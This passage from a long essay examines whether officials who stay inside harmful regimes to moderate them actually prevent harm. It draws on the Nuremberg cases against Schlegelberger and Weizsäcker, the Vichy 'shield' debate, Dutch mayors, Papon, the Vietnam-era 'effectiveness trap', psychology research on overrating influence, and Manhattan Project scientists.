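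Nevertheless the tribunal held that the defence "squares neither with the truth, logic, or the circumstances". To keep the ministry in Hitler's favour, Schlegelberger and his colleagues had done the regime's dirty work themselves. Schlegelberger drafted the basis of a law against Poles and Jews under which the courts convicted 61,836 people in 1942. He signed the decree that made the courts handle the victims of "Night and Fog", Hitler's programme for making prisoners from occupied countries disappear. He had a Jewish prisoner killed at Hitler's request, and pardoned a policeman convicted of brutality towards a suspect. The judges said it was "cold comfort" to the survivors of the courts that the police went on to kill far more people. They also thought that using courts for murder harmed the state in a way that open atrocities do not.

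The tribunal also objected that Schlegelberger resigned too late, after the damage was done. If the courts could kill thousands, it asked, "why couldn't the police slay their tens of thousands?" The calculation above leaves this out, because it treats the successor's 100 units as independent of the moderator's 60. If Schlegelberger's work made Thierack's easier, part of the 100 should also be counted against Schlegelberger.

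Several of his co-defendants also said they had stayed to keep Himmler out, yet claimed not to have known what happened in the concentration camps. The judges pointed out that these men claimed not to know about the forces they said they had been resisting. Anyone who uses the replacement argument admits to knowing what sort of government they serve.

The judges believed that Schlegelberger loathed the evil he did, and they called him a tragic character. They convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life imprisonment, the heaviest penalty in the case. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German site for history teachers, the American High Commissioner released him in 1950 on health grounds.

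### Weizsäcker and the words "no objections"

Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the foreign ministry from 1938 to 1943, argued instead that he had stayed to work against Hitler by keeping opponents of the regime in useful positions, passing information between them and perhaps helping to negotiate peace. Another American tribunal wrote "We believe him" in its *Judgment* of April 1949, but held that his reasons could count only in mitigation and were not a defence to war crimes or crimes against humanity.

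In March 1942 Adolf Eichmann of the SS asked the foreign ministry whether it objected to deporting 1,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz, and two days later the SS asked about 5,000 more. The ministry answered that it had no objections, and Weizsäcker initialled the reply. He told the court that the ministry could not have prevented the deportations. He also said that these people were already interned, at a time when Hitler was having hostages shot, and might have been safer in the East. The judges replied that the SS had asked and that he had a duty to object. They held that nobody may consent to murder in the hope of eventually getting rid of the chief murderer, because the murder is "a crime of imminent actuality" and getting rid of him is "but a future hope".

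Weizsäcker asked Military Tribunal IV to reconsider. In a December 1949 order in *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), the majority set aside his separate conviction over the invasion of Czechoslovakia and cut his sentence from seven years to five, but upheld his conviction for the deportations. One judge had argued that the ministry was merely recognising that it had no foreign-policy grounds for objecting. The majority answered that the ministry also had to advise on international law, which the deportations plainly broke. They called it "idle to speculate" whether the SS would have taken any notice. On this reasoning, Weizsäcker would have done his duty by objecting, even if the deportations had gone ahead.

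The same judges acquitted Weizsäcker over an episode a few months later. An official in The Hague wanted to strip Dutch Jews of their nationality so that Sweden, which represented Dutch interests in wartime, could not intervene for them. Weizsäcker sent the plan to the ministry's lawyers, who advised that it would not work, and the decree never appeared. The judges thought he had probably been trying to hamper the deportations, and they acquitted him even though the lawyers had also advised the police not to release any information about deaths in the camps.

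### What the tribunals rejected

Schlegelberger's judges accepted the replacement premise but held that it did not excuse him. They rejected the balance premise because of what he had done to keep the ministry. In Weizsäcker's case, the tribunal refused to consider what would have happened otherwise, at least when deciding guilt. Weizsäcker and his successor, Gustav Adolf Steengracht von Moyland, both ended up with five-year sentences, but that does not prove they did equal harm.

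Courts have good reason to reject this excuse. If each official in a ministry is a little less ruthless than the next in line, everyone except the most ruthless could use it. The judges rejected the broad idea that someone may commit serious crimes in the hope of preventing others. Taken literally, their principle would also forbid Jim to shoot one person to save nineteen, which Williams thought was probably right. Their narrower objection, that Weizsäcker traded certain deaths for a distant hope, doesn't apply to Jim, because he saves the nineteen immediately.

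Neither tribunal held that staying in office was a crime. They convicted these men for particular drafts, signatures and initials, and acquitted Weizsäcker of much else that happened while he held the same post. On this view, fear of a worse successor may be a good reason to keep a post but does not excuse committing crimes in it. But when Weizsäcker's judges dismissed his co-defendants' pleas of duress, they observed that no superior would have kept an official who constantly objected. An official who refuses every criminal order will therefore probably lose the post, and the zealot may get it after all. By the tribunals' reasoning, the official must still refuse, and the zealot is responsible for any crimes the zealot then commits.

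## Vichy France as a shield: measuring what those who stayed prevented

Historians have tried to work out how many deaths France's Vichy government prevented or caused, which the tribunals that convicted Schlegelberger and Weizsäcker did not do for those two men. After France's defeat in June 1940, German troops occupied the north and west of the country, and the French government moved to Vichy, a town in the unoccupied south. Marshal Philippe Pétain replaced the parliamentary republic there with an authoritarian regime. His supporters have argued ever since that he shielded the French, and French Jews in particular, from something worse by staying to govern. They are applying the balance premise to a state, and they can cite figures in support.

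### From Pétain's trial to Zemmour's

Pétain's lawyer, Jacques Isorni, used the shield argument at Pétain's trial in 1945. The French historian Laurent Joly (2021) quotes him as saying that only the Marshal's government had protected the French Jews, even if perhaps feebly. Robert Aron's history of Vichy made the idea respectable in 1954, with Pétain as the shield of France and General de Gaulle, in London, as its sword. Around 1970 a popular history magazine added the claim that Pierre Laval, Pétain's head of government, had struck a bargain, giving up foreign Jews to save French ones.

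Aron had relied on testimonies, as Crémieux points out, and many of the witnesses had their own conduct to defend. The American historian Robert Paxton used the German archives instead. According to La Vie des idées (2026), Paxton's 1972 book refuted the shield thesis by showing that Vichy had chosen to collaborate.

Alain Michel, a rabbi and historian living in Israel, revived a version of the shield thesis in 2012, though he calls it defamatory to describe his book as an attempt to rehabilitate the regime. The far-right essayist Éric Zemmour took up the thesis in a 2014 bestseller and claimed on television that 95 to nearly 100 percent of French Jews had been saved. He repeated in 2019 that Pétain had saved them. A Paris court acquitted him in 2021 of contesting crimes against humanity, but he later lost on appeal, and the conviction became final on 24 November 2026, as Linternaute's *Haine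 des juifs* (2026) reports. The ruling settles what Zemmour may say in public, but not what would have happened to French Jews under a different government, which historians still debate. Joly's *Anatomy of a historical falsification* (2023) responds to another book on the subject.

### Why a larger share survived in France

The shield argument starts from a real difference. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, compare three countries that Germany invaded on the same day.

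| | Jews in 1940 | Died | Share who died | Share of deportees whom local police arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% | two in three |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% | one in six |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% | one in four |

France was the only one of the three countries with a national government still in place. The Dutch and Belgian governments had gone into exile and left their senior civil servants in charge. A naive reading of the table would even suggest that fewer people died where the local police helped more.

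But the countries differed in many other ways. France had mountains and thinly populated countryside to hide in, and borders with Spain and Switzerland. The Netherlands was flat and crowded, and surrounded by Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller doubt that geography mattered much, because at least 200,000 Dutch men hid from forced labour after mid-1943. Marnix Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, is unconvinced, because better terrain could still have helped people who found no refuge.

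Timing probably mattered more. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when most of the Jews who would die had already been deported. In France and Belgium, forced labour drove many people into hiding from October 1942, so Jews there could get help sooner. Croes accepts the dates but finds that many Dutch Jews had already gone into hiding in 1942, and that the police were unusually good at catching them.

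German priorities differed too. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration full of committed Nazis, and the German police there ran the deportations almost alone. The generals who governed Belgium and occupied France cared more about the war. In the Netherlands the police deceived Jews by handing out tens of thousands of exemptions and then cancelling them, whereas after violent raids in the other two countries, the remaining Jews knew to flee. More than 90 percent of Belgium's Jews were immigrants or refugees, many of whom had already escaped persecution once.

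Ordinary French people also sheltered Jews. Le Nouvel Esprit public's *Les Juifs en France 1940-1945* notes, in introducing the historian Jacques Semelin's work, that the roughly 4,000 rescuers Israel has formally recognised cannot alone account for the survival of three quarters of the Jewish population.

With three countries to compare and at least five explanations, nobody can isolate the effect of having a government at Vichy. Survival rates also varied widely within countries. In the Dutch towns that Croes studied, 52 percent of Jews survived in Enschede and 19 percent in Winterswijk, in the next province.

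### What Vichy prevented and what it added

In *Vichy France and the Jews*, Marrus and Paxton list what the regime did without German prompting. From October 1940 its laws barred Jews, including French citizens, from government service and teaching. It limited their numbers in the professions, began confiscating their businesses and made them register their names and addresses. At that stage the Germans mainly wanted to push German Jews into the unoccupied zone. When the deportations began in 1942, the police used the registers to find Jews, and those who had lost their jobs and savings found it harder to hide.

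In July 1942 French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days. That August they rounded up several thousand foreign Jews in the unoccupied zone, where there was no German army to do it.

Vichy did treat Jewish citizens differently from foreign Jews. Joly counts 24,000 French nationals, more than 7,000 of them children, among 74,150 deportees. About half the Jews in France were citizens, so roughly 15 percent of Jewish citizens and 31 percent of foreign Jews were deported. About 85 percent of the citizens escaped deportation, so Zemmour's figure of 95 percent is wrong, but a shield theorist can still point to the gap between the two groups. If the Germans had deported citizens at the same rate as foreigners, they would have taken about 26,000 more people.

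That is a generous estimate of what Vichy prevented, because citizens spoke French and had neighbours, money and relatives in the countryside, and so would have escaped more often than foreigners under any government. Marrus and Paxton say the alleged bargain has no basis in fact, since Vichy's own laws had made citizens nearly as vulnerable as foreigners. Other historians have written that Vichy coldly sacrificed foreigners to save nationals, including Jean-Pierre Azéma and Olivier Wieviorka, whom *Vichy, Zemmour Joly, saison 2021* (EdC, 2021) quotes against Joly. These historians agree with the shield theorists about what the regime intended, but that doesn't establish whether it reduced the number of deaths.

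To answer that, we have to subtract the deportations Vichy added. If French police arrested two thirds of the deportees, they arrested about 49,000 people. If the Germans could have caught half of these people by themselves, the French police added about 25,000 deportations, which cancels almost all of the 26,000. If the Germans could have caught only a quarter, the French police added about 37,000, and Vichy clearly made things worse. The shield argument is right only if the Germans could have made most of these arrests without French help.

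Later events suggest that the Germans could not have carried out the mass arrests without Vichy's help. From October 1942 Vichy refused to continue them, mainly because Catholic bishops had protested, according to Griffioen and Zeller, though American pressure also played a part. In 1943 it also broke its promise to the Germans to strip citizenship from all the Jews who had become French since 1927. Long gaps in the deportations followed. By Serge Klarsfeld's count of the convoys, about 42,000 people were deported in 1942 and 17,000 in 1943. The refusals don't explain the whole fall, since Jews had learned to hide by then and Germany was losing the war, but the Germans did not make up for the arrests that Vichy refused to carry out.

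Both sides can use this evidence, which shows that Vichy had room for manoeuvre and saved lives when it used that room. Griffioen and Zeller even think that by collaborating earlier, the regime kept the control that later let it slow the persecution. But Joly describes the refusal of 1943 as Vichy finally using its freedom to say no. That implies it could also have refused in the summer of 1942, when refusing would have saved the most people.

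The two sides also compare Vichy with different alternatives. Shield theorists ask what would have happened with no French government at all, and imagine an outcome like that in the Netherlands. Marrus and Paxton ask what would have happened if the French administration had not taken an active part, and conclude that the actual outcome was worse. They add that the Germans were so confident of French help that they never made the effort in France that they made in Hungary. A shield theorist could reply that the Germans would have made that effort without Vichy, but the shield theorists' comparison then depends on a guess about what Berlin would have done.

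The second comparison is more useful for judging an insider, because the insider could usually have stayed and acted differently. Denmark's government stayed in office under occupation until August 1943 and passed no anti-Jewish laws, and 1.3 percent of Danish Jews died. Denmark had few Jews and was close to neutral Sweden, so its example proves little about France, but it shows that a government could stay in office without taking part in the persecution.

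### Mayors who stayed and mayors who replaced them

Comparing towns within one country removes many of these differences, and the Netherlands offers something close to an experiment. Its senior officials had instructions to stay and cooperate in the interests of the population. Van Setten, whose research NL Times (2023) describes, says the general idea was to make the best of it. German supervisors had to initial everything, but they valued the Dutch officials' expertise, and together they kept pushy and incompetent members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, out of the ministries. In the town halls, however, the Germans replaced many mayors with NSB men, so we can ask whether Jews fared worse under the replacements than under the mayors who stayed.

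Jews apparently did not, on average, survive at lower rates under pro-German mayors. Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes calculated survival rates for 306 Dutch municipalities from wartime registration lists and a memorial book of the dead. In their main statistical analysis, which covered the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish inhabitants, pro-German mayors made no significant difference, but fewer Jews survived where a larger share of the police was pro-German.

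One reading is that the mayors who stayed cooperated about as much as the Nazis who replaced other mayors. In Radboud University's *Volendam street name to be changed following investigation into wartime municipal government*, the historian Wim van Meurs estimates that ninety percent of wartime administrators did little or nothing to protect Jewish citizens, and says that those who refused to help with deportations often lost their jobs. JTA (2022) reports that in 1940 Jetze Tjalma, mayor of Hoogeveen for thirty years, volunteered a list of about 250 local Jews, the first mayor in the country to hand one over. Another reading is that mayors had little influence either way, because the German police controlled the deportations. On either reading, a typical mayor who stayed to keep out a Nazi prevented much less than he thought.

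The evidence is mixed. *Verzet en jodenvervolging in Overijssel* (Flap, Croes and colleagues, 2001) summarises an earlier analysis by Tammes of 265 municipalities. Tammes also found no effect when he compared towns, but when he compared individuals, those under an NSB mayor were less likely to survive, and the length of time they spent under one mattered. The Germans replaced mayors mainly in larger towns and places with many Jews, which could distort the comparison.

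Flap and colleagues also tested the sociologist Cornelis Lammers's idea that a "good collaborator" could soften or delay the occupier's measures while keeping his integrity. They reasoned that a town with more ordinary policemen per Jewish inhabitant was more likely to have one. In the province of Overijssel, such towns had higher Jewish survival rates. The difference between Losser, with 0.84 policemen per Jewish inhabitant, and Goor, with 0.27, corresponded to a difference in survival of about 12 percentage points. But the number of policemen is a very indirect measure of whether a town had a good collaborator, and the analysis used only 40 municipalities.

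Lammers argued in *Collaboreren op niveau* that, other things being equal, an occupied people suffers less when it collaborates at a higher level, though the moral and political risks are also greater. France fits this pattern, but Belgium and the Netherlands both left administration to senior civil servants and had very different death rates, so the level of collaboration cannot explain everything.

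The tasks officials agreed to do may matter more. Belgium's senior civil servants called their approach the policy of the lesser evil. In October 1940 they refused to issue anti-Jewish decrees because the constitution forbade it, but they let the administration carry out the ones the Germans issued. Municipal officials then compiled the registers of Jews. In 1942 the Brussels mayors refused to hand out yellow stars, and their police mostly stayed out of the round-ups. Antwerp's officials distributed the stars, and its police helped make arrests. Croes cites survival rates of 63 percent for Brussels and 35 percent for Antwerp. Antwerp was also the more antisemitic city, so its officials were not the only cause. But officials in both cities had stayed, and the refusals in Brussels did not bring on anything worse than what happened in Antwerp.

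### Maurice Papon's two defences

Maurice Papon was the second-ranking official in the Bordeaux prefecture, the French state's regional office, from 1942 to 1944. The department that dealt with Jewish affairs reported to him. Convoys took some 1,600 Jews from Bordeaux to the transit camp at Drancy, and most were sent on to Auschwitz. Papon later became head of the Paris police and a cabinet minister, and did not stand trial until October 1997.

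Papon told the court that he had been a subordinate with no real power over the deportations, and that he had used his position to get people's names struck off the lists. Both could be true of an official with very little room to act, but the more people he claimed to have rescued, the harder it was to believe that he could do nothing for the others. As with Lösener's totals, even a list of genuine names would not show what his staying had achieved, and the Germans or his colleagues may also have replaced those people with others.

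In April 1998 the jury convicted Papon of complicity in crimes against humanity for his part in arrests and detentions, but not of complicity in the killings. He received a ten-year prison sentence. In 1981 a panel of former Resistance members, whom he had asked to judge his record, had accepted that he helped the Resistance. But the panel also concluded that he should have resigned in July 1942, the month the first of those convoys left, because nobody with authority in the Resistance had asked him to stay at his post.

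## How insiders come to overrate their own influence

The former Resistance members had almost forty years of hindsight when they concluded, in 1981, that Papon should have resigned in July 1942. The judgement premise is more demanding, because it requires insiders to recognise the time to resign when it comes. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and then the White House from 1961 to 1966, watched able people fail to do this as the Vietnam War escalated. After leaving to teach at Harvard, he tried to explain in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) why so few of the officials who doubted the war had said so plainly, and why those who did had so little effect.

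### The effectiveness trap

Thomson thought an official's main asset in Washington was "effectiveness", a mysterious combination of training, style and connections. Colleagues could do serious damage just by murmuring that someone was beginning to lose effectiveness, so an official with doubts had to choose which arguments to have. Objecting in front of the president would immediately use up some effectiveness for an uncertain gain, so the official gave way in order to be effective on a later issue. The same reason to give way applied when that issue arrived, and nothing in this reasoning identified the occasion for which the official was saving influence.

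The same thought discourages resignation, because anyone who leaves gives up even a marginal chance of preventing a few bad things. Thomson believed the temptation to stay was especially strong in the United States, where a cabinet member who resigns has no seat in parliament to go back to. He had seen rich and famous men, whose place in history was secure, keep quiet for fear of losing their connection with power, so ambition alone did not explain the silence.

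Silence isn't always a mistake, since people soon stop listening to someone who objects to everything. Suppose an official faces five decisions of equal importance. She has a 10 percent chance of winning an argument over any of them, and each argument carries a one-in-four risk of losing her post. If she argues every time she can, the number of arguments she should expect to win is

0.1 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴) ≈ 0.31.

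Keeping quiet four times and arguing only at the fifth decision works better only if her silence has raised her chance of winning from 10 percent to more than 31 percent. She also has to speak when the fifth decision comes. An official in the trap assumes that her silence has raised her chances enough, and she keeps putting off speaking.

### Ball and the other licensed doubters

Some officials did voice doubts. Thomson argued that their colleagues neutralised them by making them feel at home, which he called the domestication of dissenters. The dissenter wanted to stay on board and everyone else wanted an easy conscience, so it suited both to give the doubts a regular place. Once George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express his, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and periodically asked him to speak. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good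 about having fought for righteousness. His colleagues were satisfied that they had given the case against escalation a full hearing, and they went on to escalate the war. Lyndon Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he felt a sense of dignity himself when his employer at the White House called him his "favorite dove".

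Most people judge their influence partly by whether others want to hear from them, and by that measure Ball had plenty. But colleagues who plan to hear an objection can discount it in advance. Ball had also given his warning early; the Foreign Service Journal (2021) recalls that he urged John F. Kennedy to remember the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu and stay out of Vietnam. According to The New York Review of Books, he resigned in discouragement after nearly six years in government and was careful to say that he had not resigned in protest.

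Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Nobody can rule this out, but there is some reason to doubt that Ball could have won. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, a former Johnson aide says that the president had no "peers" in his administration, and that his passion for his domestic programme was the key to his conduct in Vietnam. If so, Ball was arguing about the war's prospects when Johnson's decision depended largely on that programme.

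The doubters also helped the policy by soothing the war's critics, a job their superiors gave them because their own doubts made them good at it. One of Thomson's colleagues, a doubter with long experience of Indochina, spent about three quarters of his time on public relations. Thomson received delegations from the Women's Strike for Peace and prepared a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to put a question mark after the title and lost. An insider may remember such a fight as resistance, even though he helped produce the pamphlet.

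An insider can be wrong about the direction of their influence as well as its size. In late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who strongly opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending ground troops to the South instead, as something to bargain away at an early peace conference. Other officials who dreaded a land war urged bombing. By late 1965 the United States was doing both, and no negotiations were in sight. The planners who wanted peace may well have strengthened the case for sending troops.

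Thomson was describing one administration from memory, and he had his own conduct to explain. But he counts himself among the people who fooled themselves, which makes his account more believable than if he had said this only of others.

### McNamara and the cost of changing one's mind

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed by 1967 that the war was unwinnable, but did not say so publicly before leaving office in early 1968. The Foreign Service Journal reports that he first explained his silence as respect for Johnson. But he stayed silent as president of the World Bank, even after Richard Nixon became president and while people were still dying in the war. The effectiveness trap can explain why a serving defence secretary says nothing in public, since he may hope to persuade the president in private. It is a poor explanation for the later years, when McNamara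 no longer had any influence over the war to protect.

Another of Thomson's ideas fits those years better. He wrote that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that the stake grows with every related decision, because changing course would mean repudiating all of them. Psychologists call this escalating commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had business students play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Students whose own first choice had turned out badly put more new money into it than students who had inherited the same bad choice.

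Moderating insiders can be susceptible too, even though they never chose the policy, because they chose to stay and to accept each compromise. An official who concludes in her third year that staying no longer helps may have to admit that it wasn't helping in her second year either.

People also examine evidence less strictly when they like the conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work*, a review of research on influence, Bohns and Flynn (2013) suggest that overconfidence may persist because it protects self-esteem, or because people remember successes more vividly than failures. An official who remembers the three exemptions she won more clearly than the thirty she lost can overrate her record in good faith. A salary, or shares in the employer, gives her another reason to want to stay.

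### Do people miss a wrong that grows slowly?

Arendt thought that governments accustom people to evil by small steps, and for some years laboratory experiments seemed to confirm it. In the first of four studies in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people looked at pictures of jars holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one time in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10 percent. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Over the last six rounds, which were identical for everyone, people approved 52 percent of the inflated estimates after the slow rise and 24 percent after the jump.

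The finding no longer deserves much weight. Francesca Gino has since faced allegations of research misconduct, which she denies, and a project called Many Co-Authors records who collected and held the data for her joint papers. Its page on this paper, *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, shows that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Max Bazerman never had the raw data for any of them. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote there that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He has since published a book examining how being too trusting made him complicit, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal*.

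Experiments on people's own misconduct, rather than their tolerance of someone else's, have produced conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues in which getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify serious ones. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the chance came abruptly than when they had first committed minor ones, though the payoffs were the same.

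The psychological research therefore doesn't settle whether small steps corrupt people more than large ones. The historical cases are still some evidence of gradual corruption, since Lösener did go from the law of 1935 to the sterilisation letter. But nobody knows how common this is, and an insider who watches only for gradual change may be unprepared for a sudden and attractive offer.

### Do people overrate their control?

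The research on control has had a similar history. The psychologist Ellen Langer reported in 1975 that people think they can improve their odds in a lottery by picking their own ticket. In a related study, she and Jane Roth found that people whose early guesses about coin tosses were right thought they were better at predicting them. The entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance* in FORRT's database of replications lists two repeats of the coin study. One succeeded, with a smaller effect than expected, and the other had mixed results. If the finding carries over from coin tosses to offices, which is a big step, an insider who wins a couple of arguments in the first months may keep feeling influential for a long time.

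The lottery result is more doubtful. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may be reluctant to give up a ticket they chose even if they don't feel it is more likely to win. *Click'n'Roll*, a study by economists, found no evidence of the illusion in a gambling task that let only some subjects take control of the outcome.

The early tests also had a design problem. Collins points out in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that nobody has any control over a random event, so participants could err only by claiming too much. Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore therefore gave people varying amounts of real control. In one version, which Bohns and Flynn describe, participants had a good deal of control over an annoying timer that kept turning their screens black, but thought they had much less. The researchers concluded that people overestimate their control when they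 have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. This is another of Gino's papers, and Many Co-Authors has a page on its data, *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, so the finding needs independent confirmation. But the pattern is plausible even without any special bias, because people who are unsure tend to guess somewhere near the middle, which is too high for anyone with almost no real influence.

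### The evidence that people underrate their influence

Vanessa Bohns has spent years collecting evidence of the opposite error, that people underrate their influence. Her review, *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, covers studies in which participants asked more than 14,000 strangers for things such as filling in a questionnaire or lending a phone. On average, participants underestimated the likelihood that people would agree by 48 percent. The original paper, *If you need help, just ask* (2008), had found errors of up to 50 percent.

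People make the same error when the request is improper. In *Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions* (Bohns, Roghanizad and Xu, 2013), students had to get three strangers to sign a statement falsely saying that they had heard about a new course. The students expected to have to ask 8.5 people on average, but needed to ask only 4.4. Of the 44 students in the analysis, 40 had been too pessimistic. The researchers attribute this to people not realising how awkward it is for others to refuse them face to face.

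People underestimate how many strangers will agree to a request made in person, but overestimate how many will agree by email. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers to complete a questionnaire. The students who asked in person expected about five to agree, and seven did. Those who asked by email expected between five and six to agree, but an average of 0.2 did.

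An official trying to change a superior's mind is in a different position from a student with a clipboard. Ministers routinely refuse people, and a president who has made someone his official doubter can turn him down without embarrassment. Bohns and Flynn themselves expect people to overestimate their influence in some circumstances, including when they have little of it, for instance because several people are trying to persuade the same listener of different things, and when they compare themselves with others, since most people think they are better than average. Both circumstances apply to the insider who stays to moderate, and the replacement premise depends on the second, a comparison with others. They proposed these exceptions without testing them, and none of the experiments reproduces an official's relationship with a minister, but overestimation is still the better guess there.

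Bohns's findings fit the insider's dealings with colleagues more closely. An official who asks a subordinate to process an order may not realise how hard it would be for the subordinate to refuse. She may also underestimate how much her staying makes the work look normal to colleagues, which is the effect Luban worries about. She could then overrate the good she does with the minister and underrate the harm she does to her colleagues' judgement, and both mistakes would favour staying.

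Bohns and Flynn also think that employees who underrate their influence keep quiet about wrongdoing. This suggests a second way an official may fall into the effectiveness trap, by overrating her future influence and underrating what an objection would achieve today.

### Three different mistakes

An insider who stays too long may have overestimated how much difference she made. She still sees the wrong clearly, and she would leave if she knew her actual effect. Lösener, at least, made this mistake when he counted the people he had saved.

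Or she may have stopped seeing the wrong, which an accurate estimate of her own influence would not correct. Luban imagines an official to whom radical measures gradually seem less radical, and who can no longer tell whether he is moderating the leader's agenda or it is changing him. Thomson recalled a meeting in late 1964 about how heavily to bomb, which an assistant secretary of state settled by saying that the orchestration should be "mainly violins, but with periodic touches of brass". He wrote that his biggest shock on returning to Harvard was realising that the students around him could be among the numbers on the planners' charts.

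An official may also see all this and still change the point at which she would resign. After the air strikes began in 1965, Thomson and others kept going by telling themselves that they would "be in a conference in six months", and after six months they could say it again. An official who meant to resign if the bombing started, and now means to resign if troops go in, knows that the bombing is wrong and that she didn't stop it.

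People are bad at predicting how such limits hold up under pressure. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Bohns and Flynn report that outsiders expected about one volunteer in 800 to continue to the highest voltage, and that 65 percent did. Guesses in later surveys have been as high as 39 percent, still far too low.

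One of Gino and Bazerman's studies shows how an experimenter could separate the last two mistakes, though its numbers are no longer reliable. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting estimates of a sum of money, participants made their own estimate and were paid only if it was accurate. Those who had watched the estimates rise slowly to $14 guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. If those figures are right, the slow rise slightly distorted what people saw, but many of them had approved amounts they didn't believe.

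### Checks an insider could run

An insider can test her influence by writing down, before each argument, what she expects to achieve and how likely she thinks it is, and giving the list to an outsider to score later. Suppose she gives herself an even chance in each of ten separate arguments and wins one. If her estimate were right, she would win one or none only about 1 percent of the time, so she should stop believing it. The scorer should look at the policy some months later, not at who won the meeting, because a win may not last. Moltke halted the decree on citizenship, but the government issued it within three weeks.

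The list can't show what would have happened without Hanne Vik, but a rough comparison is possible in some offices. If her deputy decides the cases while she is on leave, she can count how many people he exempts. He may be following her instructions, or behaving well because she is coming back, so the count probably overstates how many he would exempt if she left for good.

Scoring predictions won't help an insider who no longer notices the wrong being done. She needs to describe an ordinary week's work in plain words to someone who has never worked there, or who has left, and listen to the reaction. Colleagues are less useful because their standards may have shifted along with hers. Official secrecy limits what she can tell an outsider, and under a violent regime any written record is dangerous. Moltke's letters to his wife, recording his defeats and his fear of being corrupted, came close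 to serving as both checks.

An insider can guard against a moving limit by listing, on her first day, the acts that would make her leave, and giving a copy to someone who will hold her to it. A fixed departure date is a cruder safeguard. The Washington Post's *Can Dr. Birx and Dr. Fauci Serve President Trump in Good Conscience?* (2020), by an official who stayed on from Barack Obama's National Security Council staff to Trump's, defends staying. But it also quotes Thomson on the effectiveness trap and warns that the distinction between shaping a system and being corrupted by it "can become invisible". After months of wondering how long to stay, the official left when the rotation ended and a capable successor was in place. An insider without such a successor would lose more by keeping to the date.

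In a distantly related experiment, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, Welsh and his colleagues reduced the slide from small misdeeds to large ones by putting people in a "prevention focus", a more vigilant frame of mind. They induced it only for the experiment, whereas an insider would have to keep it up for years. No one appears to have tested prediction lists, outside scorers or written limits with officials deciding whether to stay. Forecasting tournaments regularly score written predictions, but those predictions are about public events, and what would have happened without a particular official never becomes public.

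## Scientists who stayed in nuclear weapons programmes

In the 1940s very few people knew how to build a nuclear weapon, so governments needed these scientists' advice and would have struggled to replace them. Scientists who opposed what their governments were doing might therefore expect more leeway than lawyers or administrators, whom a minister can usually replace. They also put much of their advice in writing before anyone knew how things would turn out, so their influence is easier to check than that of Thomson's colleagues in Washington.

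### Leaving Los Alamos without giving a reason

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to return to Britain.

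Security officers had a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but he had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The head of intelligence insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving Los Alamos, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. His colleagues could hardly follow his example, because they did not know his real reason for leaving.

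In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the German danger had passed. When Rotblat asked others why they had stayed, they most often mentioned curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Several had meant to raise the question of its use after the first test, or after the war. Like officials in the effectiveness trap, they kept putting off the argument. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

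### Arguing against a surprise attack

Most of the scientists who objected from inside in 1945 worked in Chicago, where the laboratory had finished the main part of its task. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) observes that this gave them more time and distance for second thoughts than the scientists at Los Alamos, who were still building the bomb. With their main task done, the Chicago scientists also had less work they could threaten to withhold.

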